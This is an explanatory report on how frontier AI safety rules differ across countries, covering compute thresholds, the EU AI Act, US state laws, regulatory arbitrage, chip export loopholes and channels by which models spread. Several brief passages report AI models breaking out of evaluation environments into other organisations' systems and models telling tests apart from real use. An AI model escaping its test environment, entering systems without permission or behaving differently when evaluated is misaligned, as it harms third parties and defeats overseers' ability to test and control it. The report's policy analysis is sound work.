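# National variation in frontier AI safety rules: what can differ and what needs a common minimum

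## Frontier AI safety rules and where countries differ

Frontier AI safety rules are the laws and voluntary commitments under which developers of the most capable AI models test, secure and report on those models. The European Union, China, South Korea and a few US states have binding rules that apply to such models. The US federal government, Japan and the United Kingdom rely mainly on cooperation. Even the binding rules differ widely in which models they cover, what they require of developers and what penalties they set for violations.

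Many of these differences don't affect people in other countries. If a country bans AI in its schools, the ban may help or hurt its own pupils, but pupils in a neighbouring country without a ban are no worse off. Other differences can harm people abroad. If a country lets developers skip the test for whether a model can help someone attack computer networks, a developer there may release a model that gives such help. Attackers anywhere may then use it, and most of the victims may live in countries that kept the test. So which safety rules can vary between countries, and which need a uniform floor, meaning a minimum that every participating country must meet and any may exceed?

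### What a frontier model is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and do many other tasks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier models by capability, without a numerical threshold, because the frontier keeps moving.

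Legislators mostly want a numerical threshold, since developers need to know in advance whether a law will apply. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. Compute is a rough proxy for danger, which was one reason California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes his warning that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

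Four stages of a model's life matter for regulation. In training, a developer uses thousands of chips to process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Staff then use the model internally, to test it and to help with the company's research. At release, outsiders get access through an app or a programming interface. The weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can still watch for misuse, add filters or switch the model off. Some developers go on to publish the weights, which lets anyone download and run the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model like this once its weights are public.

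AI models can cause harm before they are released. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models running in a test environment had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, as reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A rule that applied only from release could not have prevented this kind of accident.

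### The main kinds of duty

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the duty that addresses the danger most directly. Testers set the model tasks such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, or coaching a novice through steps towards a biological weapon, and the developer compares the results with a level that calls for extra safeguards. These tests have become less dependable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from over 100 experts, says that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so tests may miss a dangerous ability.

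Securing the weights means protecting the files, and the machines that hold them, from thieves and unauthorised staff. A safety framework is a document that sets out which risks a developer tests for, what results would make it act and what it would then do. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell an authority about serious failures within a fixed time. In an outside audit, someone other than the developer checks the tests or the controls. The heaviest duty is approval before release, which means outsiders get no access until a regulator consents.

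CSIS found four measures in all nine frameworks it compared: a safety framework, publication of that framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The frameworks differ on outside audits. Legislators in California and New York each put an audit requirement in a bill, then removed it under industry pressure, while Illinois kept one in SB 315, which takes effect in 2027. SB 1047 required the ability to shut a model down completely, but no later state bill in the comparison does.

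### The rules in December 2026

| Regime | Scope and threshold | Main duties | Penalties | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models on the EU market; presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, or designation | Notify the Commission; evaluate; assess and reduce risk; report serious incidents; cybersecurity | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
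| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The same models, if the developer signs | Safety framework; outside evaluation, with exceptions; incident reports in 2 to 15 days | None of its own | No; one way to show compliance with the Act |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework; incident reports in 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; whistleblower protection | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes; since January 2026 |
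| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Registration; published framework; incident reports in 72 hours, or 24 if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yes; from 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Frontier models of six signatories; no compute threshold | Internal controls; internal checking team; outside auditor; board committee | None | No |
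| China | Mainly AI services for the public; no compute threshold | Filing; labelling; ethics review; risk assessment | Vary by statute | Yes |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | Identify, assess and reduce risk; monitor for incidents | Up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least a year | Yes; since 22 January 2026 |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | AI in general; no threshold | Cooperate with government policy | None | A statute, but without enforceable safety duties |
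| United Kingdom | Models that developers submit for testing | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute | None | No frontier statute at the start of 2026 |

Europe's rules are the broadest. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure.

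The wording of the EU AI Act has two limits that matter to other countries. First, the systemic risks it covers are those "at Union level", defined by their impact on the Union market. Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks protects people in Brazil just as well, but as a by-product. Second, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, so a model that a company only uses in-house may not be covered. California's SB 53 goes further on internal use by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of the catastrophic risk it poses.

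The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

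An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the duties on frontier models, and it widened the AI Office's powers, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The 10^25 threshold may still change, since the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists it as under review.

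Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while others must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already accepted as safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. Signatories must also assign four responsibilities within the company, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code's weak point is verification. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which civil society groups and researchers object that the most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. The letter's signatories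 want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act, which closely follows California's law, on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which must publish a framework and follow it. The two states' laws still differ on reporting times and on whistleblowers, whom the New York text no longer protects. New York opened its registration portal in November, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

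It is uncertain how many developers these laws cover. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS inferred that the California and New York thresholds would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but Anthropic is also among the expected registrants. Outsiders have to estimate a model's compute, so public figures are an unreliable guide to which developers are covered. Still, the choice of threshold makes a large difference. On Epoch AI's figures, the European threshold covered about eighteen models and the American one covered three.

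The penalties differ even more. For a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million in the European Union and $1 million for a first violation in New York. South Korea's maximum is about $20,000, which is negligible for a frontier developer, though a public finding of breach might still hurt the company.

No US federal statute governs frontier safety. The nearest thing is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (given as SpaceX in later lists). Each company is to run controls on its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee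 all of this. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

The accord had no deadlines until December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company has now committed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Unlike California and New York, the accord asks for an outside audit, but a signatory that dropped its auditor would face no fine.

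The federal government also reviews some models before release, again by agreement with their developers. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a further voluntary framework that came out of a White House meeting in August. The government can also impose binding restrictions. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS.

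China's rules are legally binding, but they have no separate tier for frontier models. They grew out of measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services, and providers of many public-facing services must file with the authorities. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* traces the later additions: labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, a Cybersecurity Law amendment that has strengthened risk assessment since 1 January 2026, and a trial guideline of April 2026 on ethics review. Under the guideline, experts organised by government departments must review systems that can influence public opinion or make autonomous decisions in safety-critical areas. This is closer to pre-release approval than anything in the EU or the US, although much of it concerns content and public opinion more than cyberattacks or loss of control.

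South Korea's AI Basic Act resembles the American state laws in its threshold and the European Act in its duty to manage risk throughout a model's life. Japan's 2025 statute lets the government investigate and advise, but relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The United Kingdom has focused on expertise through its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models with their developers' consent.

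### Reasons to let rules vary, and reasons not to

People in different countries want different things from AI law, so a single rule would go against what some of them want. The EU's code includes large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks a developer must manage. The American state laws cover only catastrophes, such as an event that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Testing cannot settle which list of risks is right, because the choice depends on values. But all the lists include cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most include loss of control over AI. Differing values are therefore a much stronger reason to let rules vary on manipulation and rights than on mass-casualty risks, which every government on either side of the Atlantic that has legislated on frontier AI safety already wants to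 prevent.

Variation also lets governments test different rules. CSIS describes the American states as test beds whose results Congress could use. From 2027, Illinois will require outside audits, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they had one. Researchers could compare the two approaches after a few years, but the comparison would be imperfect because the same few companies operate under both laws, and an audit for Illinois covers a model that Californians also use. The people who draft the rules also do not work independently. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. When the danger crosses borders, people who never agreed to the experiment also bear some of the losses from a weak rule.

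Governments also don't know which measures work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy and don't argue for or against common rules, but the dilemma helps in weighing such rules. Common rules make acting too early riskier, because a mistaken test is harder to repeal when forty countries have agreed on it than when it is in a single statute. The compute thresholds are a warning, since the EU's is already under review. Waiting is risky too. After the Hugging Face break-in, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post.

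The case against variation starts from gaps in incident reporting. Qiao and colleagues assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A country without such arrangements cannot warn its neighbours, even if it wants to.

Differences among countries that do have rules cause more ordinary problems. If a serious cybersecurity breach counted as an incident everywhere, a company's report would be due in New York within 72 hours, in the EU within five days under the code, and in California within fifteen days. The company can cope with this by working to the shortest deadline. Differing definitions of an incident are harder to work around, because authorities that count different events cannot easily pool their records. Each authority then learns about a new kind of failure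 mainly from the cases that fall under its own law.

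## Moving models, training and products to escape a rule

A developer that works to the shortest reporting deadline is applying the strictest rule to its whole business. It could instead make a separate version of its product or procedures for the strict country, stop serving that country, or move whatever the rule covers somewhere else. Moving is regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity, company or product under a laxer country's rules to avoid a stricter country's.

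Tshilidzi Marwala's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (United Nations University, 2026) warns that AI developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with fewer restrictions, and that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. It compares AI developers to merchants who docked a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. The article names no developer that has moved, but firms may still do so if moving costs less than the alternatives.

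### What decides a firm's choice

Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in a strict country, before compliance costs (all figures here are invented). Testing its models to that country's standard costs $50 million a year. If the developer also holds back releases elsewhere until the tests are done, it loses another $30 million. A separate version for the strict country would avoid the delay elsewhere, but costs $100 million to build and maintain.

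Complying everywhere then costs $80 million and a separate version costs $150 million, so the developer complies everywhere. If the delay elsewhere cost $200 million, complying everywhere would cost $250 million and the separate version would be cheaper. Withdrawing makes sense only if the cheapest way of complying costs more than the $2 billion the developer makes there. So whether a firm stays depends mostly on the size of the market, and how it complies depends on the cost of splitting the product.

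Whether moving is worthwhile depends on what the rule attaches to.

| What the rule attaches to | What a firm must change to escape it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Where the computing happens | The data centre it uses | US chip controls on China, until November 2026 |
| Where the company has its seat | Its headquarters, or its parent company's | The US rule of November 2026 on rented chips |
| Where the customers are | Its customers | The EU AI Act |

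Training is easier to move than a company's headquarters or its customers. A developer can rent chips in another country over the internet while its staff stay where they are. Moving a headquarters takes longer, and key staff may refuse to go. A company can't move its customers, so it can escape a country's rule on sales only if it stops selling there.

The EU AI Act is mostly a rule of this last kind. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a study of supranational AI rules, notes that the Act binds providers outside the EU if the results of their systems affect people inside it. The Act would therefore still bind a developer that moved from Paris to Texas, unless the developer also gave up its European customers.

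A rule that applies to sales may still miss models that a company uses only in-house. One such model, a research model, had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the AI Act may cover models that developers never release, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. If the courts reject that reading, a developer could run a dangerous model in-house in a country with laxer rules without breaking EU law. Most of the leading American developers wouldn't have to move, since they already train and test their models in the United States.

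### Four possible outcomes worldwide

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe these choices as a game between governments and companies. A government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade. The government can then tolerate evasion or step up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds the result too costly can leave. The possible outcomes are therefore no rule, effective compliance, partial evasion or companies withdrawing.

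When many countries set rules at once, the three researchers see four possible outcomes. In the first, which they call "benign fragmentation", each country keeps its own rules and accepts some evasion. They think this can work if compliance is cheap and economies of scale matter little. Second, if the differences become too expensive, governments may harmonise their rules through treaties or mutual recognition, as competition authorities have partly done for mergers. Third, one large market may set the standard for everyone. In the fourth outcome, countries insist on fully separate regimes whatever the cost, and companies have to build different products or abandon some markets. China already comes close to this with its controls on training data and foreign AI systems.

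Governments face what *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes as a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation. A government that ignores what companies do abroad leaves them room to escape its rules. Extending its law abroad closes this loophole but may put companies under conflicting demands. Countries with similar interests may then form clubs with common rules, although competition over AI divides them.

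The three researchers expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of what matters most to them, such as computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate selectively on the rest. They think neither global harmonisation nor worldwide adoption of a European standard is likely in the short to medium term. When they made this forecast in 2025, the Trump administration had rescinded several Biden-era safety measures and Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. They suggested that this might encourage companies to move to the United States. The Senate removed the proposed ban that July, and California and New York went on to pass their frontier laws, so the United States now offers less of an escape than it seemed to then. The forecast about computing infrastructure has proved more accurate, as the chip rule of November 2026 shows.

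### The Brussels effect

A strict rule can also spread to countries that never adopted it. When the EU required USB-C charging ports, Apple switched to them worldwide, because one design was cheaper than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this mechanism in a 2012 article, *The Brussels Effect*. Bradford argues that it requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, a preference for strict rules, a regulated target that cannot easily move elsewhere and a product that is costly to make in different versions.

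The last two conditions largely determine whether arbitrage or the Brussels effect should prevail. Arbitrage should prevail if a rule applies to something mobile, such as a training run, and the firm can move it without losing customers. The Brussels effect should prevail if the rule applies to customers in a large market and treating them differently from other customers would be expensive for the firm.

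Firms can split some frontier safety duties by country more easily than others. A developer can show a label or apply a content filter only to users in one country, and it can write a separate incident report for each authority. Weight security is much harder to limit to one country, because a thief can copy the weights from whichever data centre has the weakest protection. Testing for dangerous capabilities falls in between. Once a developer has tested a model for the EU, the results apply to the same model everywhere, and it would be strange to ignore them in the United States. But the developer can release the model in the United States before testing it for the EU. The Brussels effect can therefore extend the benefit of EU testing to other countries without ensuring that the testing happens before release there.

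So far there is little direct evidence of a Brussels effect from the AI Act. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) looked for European law in the privacy policies of AI companies. Providers used the terminology of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2016, but only Mistral, a French company, referred explicitly to the AI Act, and only in a supplementary document. This is a weak test of the safety rules, because companies have little reason to mention tests for cyberattack skills in a privacy policy, and the study came out before the Commission could enforce the Act's duties on frontier models.

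The overlap between laws is more promising. CSIS found that, besides the four measures common to all nine frameworks, nearly all of them require security measures such as protecting model weights from unauthorised access. A developer that complies with one of these laws has therefore done much of the work for the others, which makes it cheaper to comply everywhere. It is hard to say how much of this overlap is due to the EU, since many companies had voluntarily written safety frameworks before any law required them, and legislators may have copied those.

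### Models withheld from Europe

Developers have threatened to leave over AI rules more often than they have left. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In August 2024 OpenAI warned in a letter that California's SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. But the bill covered developers doing business in California wherever they had their headquarters, so a company that moved to Texas would have gained little unless it also gave up its Californian customers.

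However, some models have been delayed in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 11% of these releases, or about 40, reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. The figure for the United Kingdom was 7%, according to Figueiredo's (2026) report on the study for the news service MLex.

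Not all of these delays were due to regulation, and privacy law explains most of those that were. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release in this period, though they cautioned that enforcement could change that. Consistent with this, companies also held models back in the United Kingdom, which has no equivalent of the AI Act but kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU.

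The companies' motives are disputed. CEPA, a Washington think tank, writes that many European policymakers suspect American firms of deliberately slowing their launches to undermine the new rules. The firms say they are being prudent and cite the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Counting delays cannot settle the dispute, because a tactical delay looks the same as a cautious one.

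Smaller developers seem more likely to change the product than to leave. In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at small European tech companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, mostly on data handling and safety checks, while 60% said they had not. Few if any of these companies train frontier models, so the survey is better evidence of the general burden of compliance than of the effect of the duties in Article 55.

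Withholding a model from Europe is a form of withdrawal, since the developer gives up European customers for a time but moves nothing. Lancieri and colleagues count withdrawal as a loss of technology that still protects the country's citizens. It does protect them from harm caused by using the product, such as bad medical advice, but only partly. Fortune (2025) reported that Europeans were increasingly using virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, to reach AI tools that companies had withheld. Withdrawal gives Europeans almost no protection from cyberattacks, since attackers elsewhere can still use the model.

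None of this shows that frontier developers would stay put under stricter rules. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that most risk management was still voluntary, so developers had few binding rules to escape. Even the EU's duties became enforceable only in August. The lack of recorded moves is encouraging, but developers had little to gain from moving during this period.

### Chinese laboratories and rented chips

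The clearest case of AI developers going abroad to get round a rule involves computing power. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, especially those of Nvidia, the leading designer. These controls depended mainly on where the chips went, so a Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in a data centre in another country and use it over the internet. For example, Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor, Malaysia, for the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to the *New York Times*, as cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

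In *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, Hess (2026) wrote in early November that Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, was seeking remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe. Hess calls this a loophole, since American law did not then restrict cloud companies' sales of computing power to Chinese customers.

Smuggling, by contrast, breaks the rule outright. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. But the line between smuggling and legal rental can be unclear. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the US government now makes contestable claims about the legal status of some earlier rentals.

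The government moved to close the rental loophole with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, said it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A supplier now needs a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that sells significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

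"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Leading developers train on tens of thousands of chips or more.

The drafters anticipated several ways to avoid the rule. The rule counts the chips in linked data centres together, so a customer cannot stay under the threshold by spreading its work over several sites. Nor can a customer avoid the rule by renting through a foreign subsidiary, because the location of the parent company's headquarters counts. The rule also covers a data centre that bought its chips for other customers and later switches to Chinese customers. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February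 2027, to obtain a licence. Exports of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence too, except for American-owned users.

Early reports suggest that the rule will slow Chinese laboratories' model releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Another Chinese laboratory, Z.AI, may have to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, to early 2027 or later. But that model was already late, partly because American companies had got better at preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. These forecasts come from unnamed sources, and Chinese companies have an interest in how severe the rule appears. It is too early to measure any effect because the 90 days have not ended.

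The chip case shows that developers can move training to another country. Chinese laboratories used computing power abroad without moving their staff or headquarters, and the US government took four years to write a rule against it. A safety rule that covered only training runs within a country's borders would probably be just as easy to escape.

The case shows much less about whether developers would go abroad to avoid safety duties. An export control withholds something a laboratory badly needs, and the laboratory cannot get it by testing its models more carefully. Without overseas chips, Moonshot would perhaps have had half as many major releases. A developer facing a safety test can pay for the test and carry on, so it has far less reason to move. The new rule also works because the United States controls the supply of chips worldwide. A government that wanted to enforce safety tests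 abroad would need comparable leverage, such as control over access to a large market.

### Evidence from banks and carbon emissions

Economists have measured regulatory arbitrage for longer in banking, where rules also differ between countries and money moves easily. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) compared lending from 26 countries to 120 others between 1996 and 2007 with surveys of how strictly each country regulated its banks. It found that banks transferred funds to countries with fewer regulations, and that the link was significantly stronger when the receiving country was developed and protected property and creditors well.

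A frontier AI developer that moved to escape a rule would probably choose a rich country with weak rules. It needs reliable electricity, chips, engineers and courts that protect its investment, which rules out most countries with no AI law. If so, a common minimum agreed by a few dozen well-equipped countries would remove most of the attractive destinations, even if many other countries stayed out.

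Besides moving funds, banks may respond to strict rules at home by taking more risks abroad. *"When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play"* (Ongena, Popov and Udell, 2013) examined this using data on lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries. Banks whose home countries restricted their activities more tightly, or set higher minimum capital requirements, had lower lending standards abroad. The link was stronger where home supervisors were less efficient. Both studies rely on correlations, and countries with different banking rules also differ in other ways. Still, the second study suggests that a strict rule at home can lead firms to take more risk abroad unless the supervisor also watches what they do there, as bank supervisors try to do.

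The best estimates of how much changing a rule can reduce moves to escape it come from climate policy. When one group of countries makes emissions expensive, some production and fuel use shift elsewhere. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the cut at home. At 14% leakage, a cut of 100 tonnes at home comes with a rise of 14 tonnes abroad. A border charge, which makes importers pay for the carbon emitted in producing their goods, is meant to reduce leakage.

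Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?*, combined 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Carbon leakage was typically 5% to 25% without a border charge (mean 14%) and ranged from −5% to 15% with one (mean 6%). After allowing for other differences between the models, they found that the charge lowered leakage by 6 percentage points. Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford (2012) compared results from twelve groups that modelled the same policies and found a smaller effect, with average leakage falling from 12% to 8%.

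These estimates come from simulations, and studies of actual trade disagree with one another. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, increased the carbon embodied in their imports from countries without such targets by about 8%. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) found no evidence of leakage from the EU's emissions trading system. The system gave manufacturers many of their permits free, so firms had little reason to leave. Few firms will move operations to escape a weak or cheap rule, which is a further reason not to read too much into the lack of moves by AI developers so far.

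A border charge works much like a rule attached to sales, because a steelmaker that moves abroad still pays when it sells to its old customers. The AI Act already attaches its rules to sales. But a border charge does not stop all leakage. When one region uses less fuel, the world price falls and others burn more, even if no factory moves. AI risk can also cross borders without any firm moving, most simply when a developer publishes a model's weights.

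## How models and know-how spread across borders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, people in every country gain its capabilities. Publication is one form of model diffusion, the spread of a model's capabilities to other countries by download, copying, theft, remote access or shared know-how. One country's safety rules can control some of these channels much better than others.

| Channel | What crosses the border | How fast | Can anyone recall it? | Whose rule could stop it |
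|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The whole model | Hours | No | The publisher's country |
| Remote access | Answers and actions, one request at a time | Seconds | The provider can end access, but users keep past answers | The provider's country and, less reliably, the customer's |
| Distillation | Answers, which another laboratory trains on | Weeks to months | No, once the second model exists | Mainly the country of the original developer |
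| Theft of weights | The whole model, including versions never released | Hours, once the thief is inside | No | The country where the weights are stored |
| Know-how | Methods, in papers or in people's heads | Days to read, months to use | No | The country where the researchers work, within limits |

### Published weights and remote access

Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which can be downloaded in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second. Running the model is harder, because just holding the weights in memory takes about 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A company, a government or a criminal group could rent them.

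*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a model's publication can't be undone and that users can remove a published model's safeguards. Therefore, only the publisher's own country has a good opportunity to intervene, and only before publication. Afterwards, other governments can ban companies on their territory from hosting the model, but they can do little about private copies.

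Few governments are ready to use that opportunity. Of the 24 countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for governing data, supply chains and open-source AI. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). China, where most of the leading open-weight models come from, proposed export controls in October. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malware, and restrict AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. The draft's reach depends largely on whether a general-purpose model that can also hack would count as such a tool.

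Governments also have good reasons to hesitate before restricting open-weight models. These models let hospitals keep their data on their own machines and let researchers study a model from the inside. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. These benefits cross borders as easily as the risks, so a country that stops its developers from publishing models also withholds the benefits from people abroad.

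With remote access, a customer in Brazil can have a model in a Virginia data centre answer a question or carry out a task. The provider keeps the weights, so it controls who can use the model. The provider's government can order it to exclude foreigners, as the United States did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. The customer's government can regulate sales, although customers can use virtual private networks to get around such rules. Remote access is the easiest channel to control, but controlling it becomes much less useful once an open-weight model has the same capability, because a cloud company in any country can then offer that model.

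### Distillation, theft and know-how

A laboratory that distils a model trains its own model on the original's answers, so it can't copy anything the original refuses to give. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain a weakness in Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 on average.

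American developers block many hacking requests, so a lab that learned from their models would have seen few worked examples of hacking. But Moonshot may instead have trained K3 less on hacking, and the test results fit both explanations equally well.

The original developer's country has the best chance of stopping distillation, for instance by requiring developers to detect customers who collect answers in bulk. The copying laboratory's country could also forbid it, but has little incentive to if its own industry benefits. Better defences already seem to have some effect, since they were one reason for the delay to Z.AI's next flagship model.

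A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, even if the developer has withheld it from the public as too dangerous, so theft can completely defeat a release rule. Only the country where the weights are stored can require protection in advance, and every country with a copy has to do so. Sharing weights with a small group carries a similar risk. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights on a public forum. Theft may become easier as open-weight models get better at breaking into company networks.

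Know-how is the hardest to contain. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and developers everywhere adopted it. Engineers who change employers take unpublished methods with them. Sometimes just knowing that something works helps. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January, with open weights and a paper on the method. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts R1 130 days behind o1.

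A government could classify some research or restrict which foreign companies its engineers may join. Broad restrictions would also hold back safety research, which spreads through the same papers and people.

### How far open-weight models trail

Theft and distillation happen in secret, so nobody can measure their speed well. Published weights are easier to study because anyone can test an open-weight model and find out when a closed model first matched its performance.

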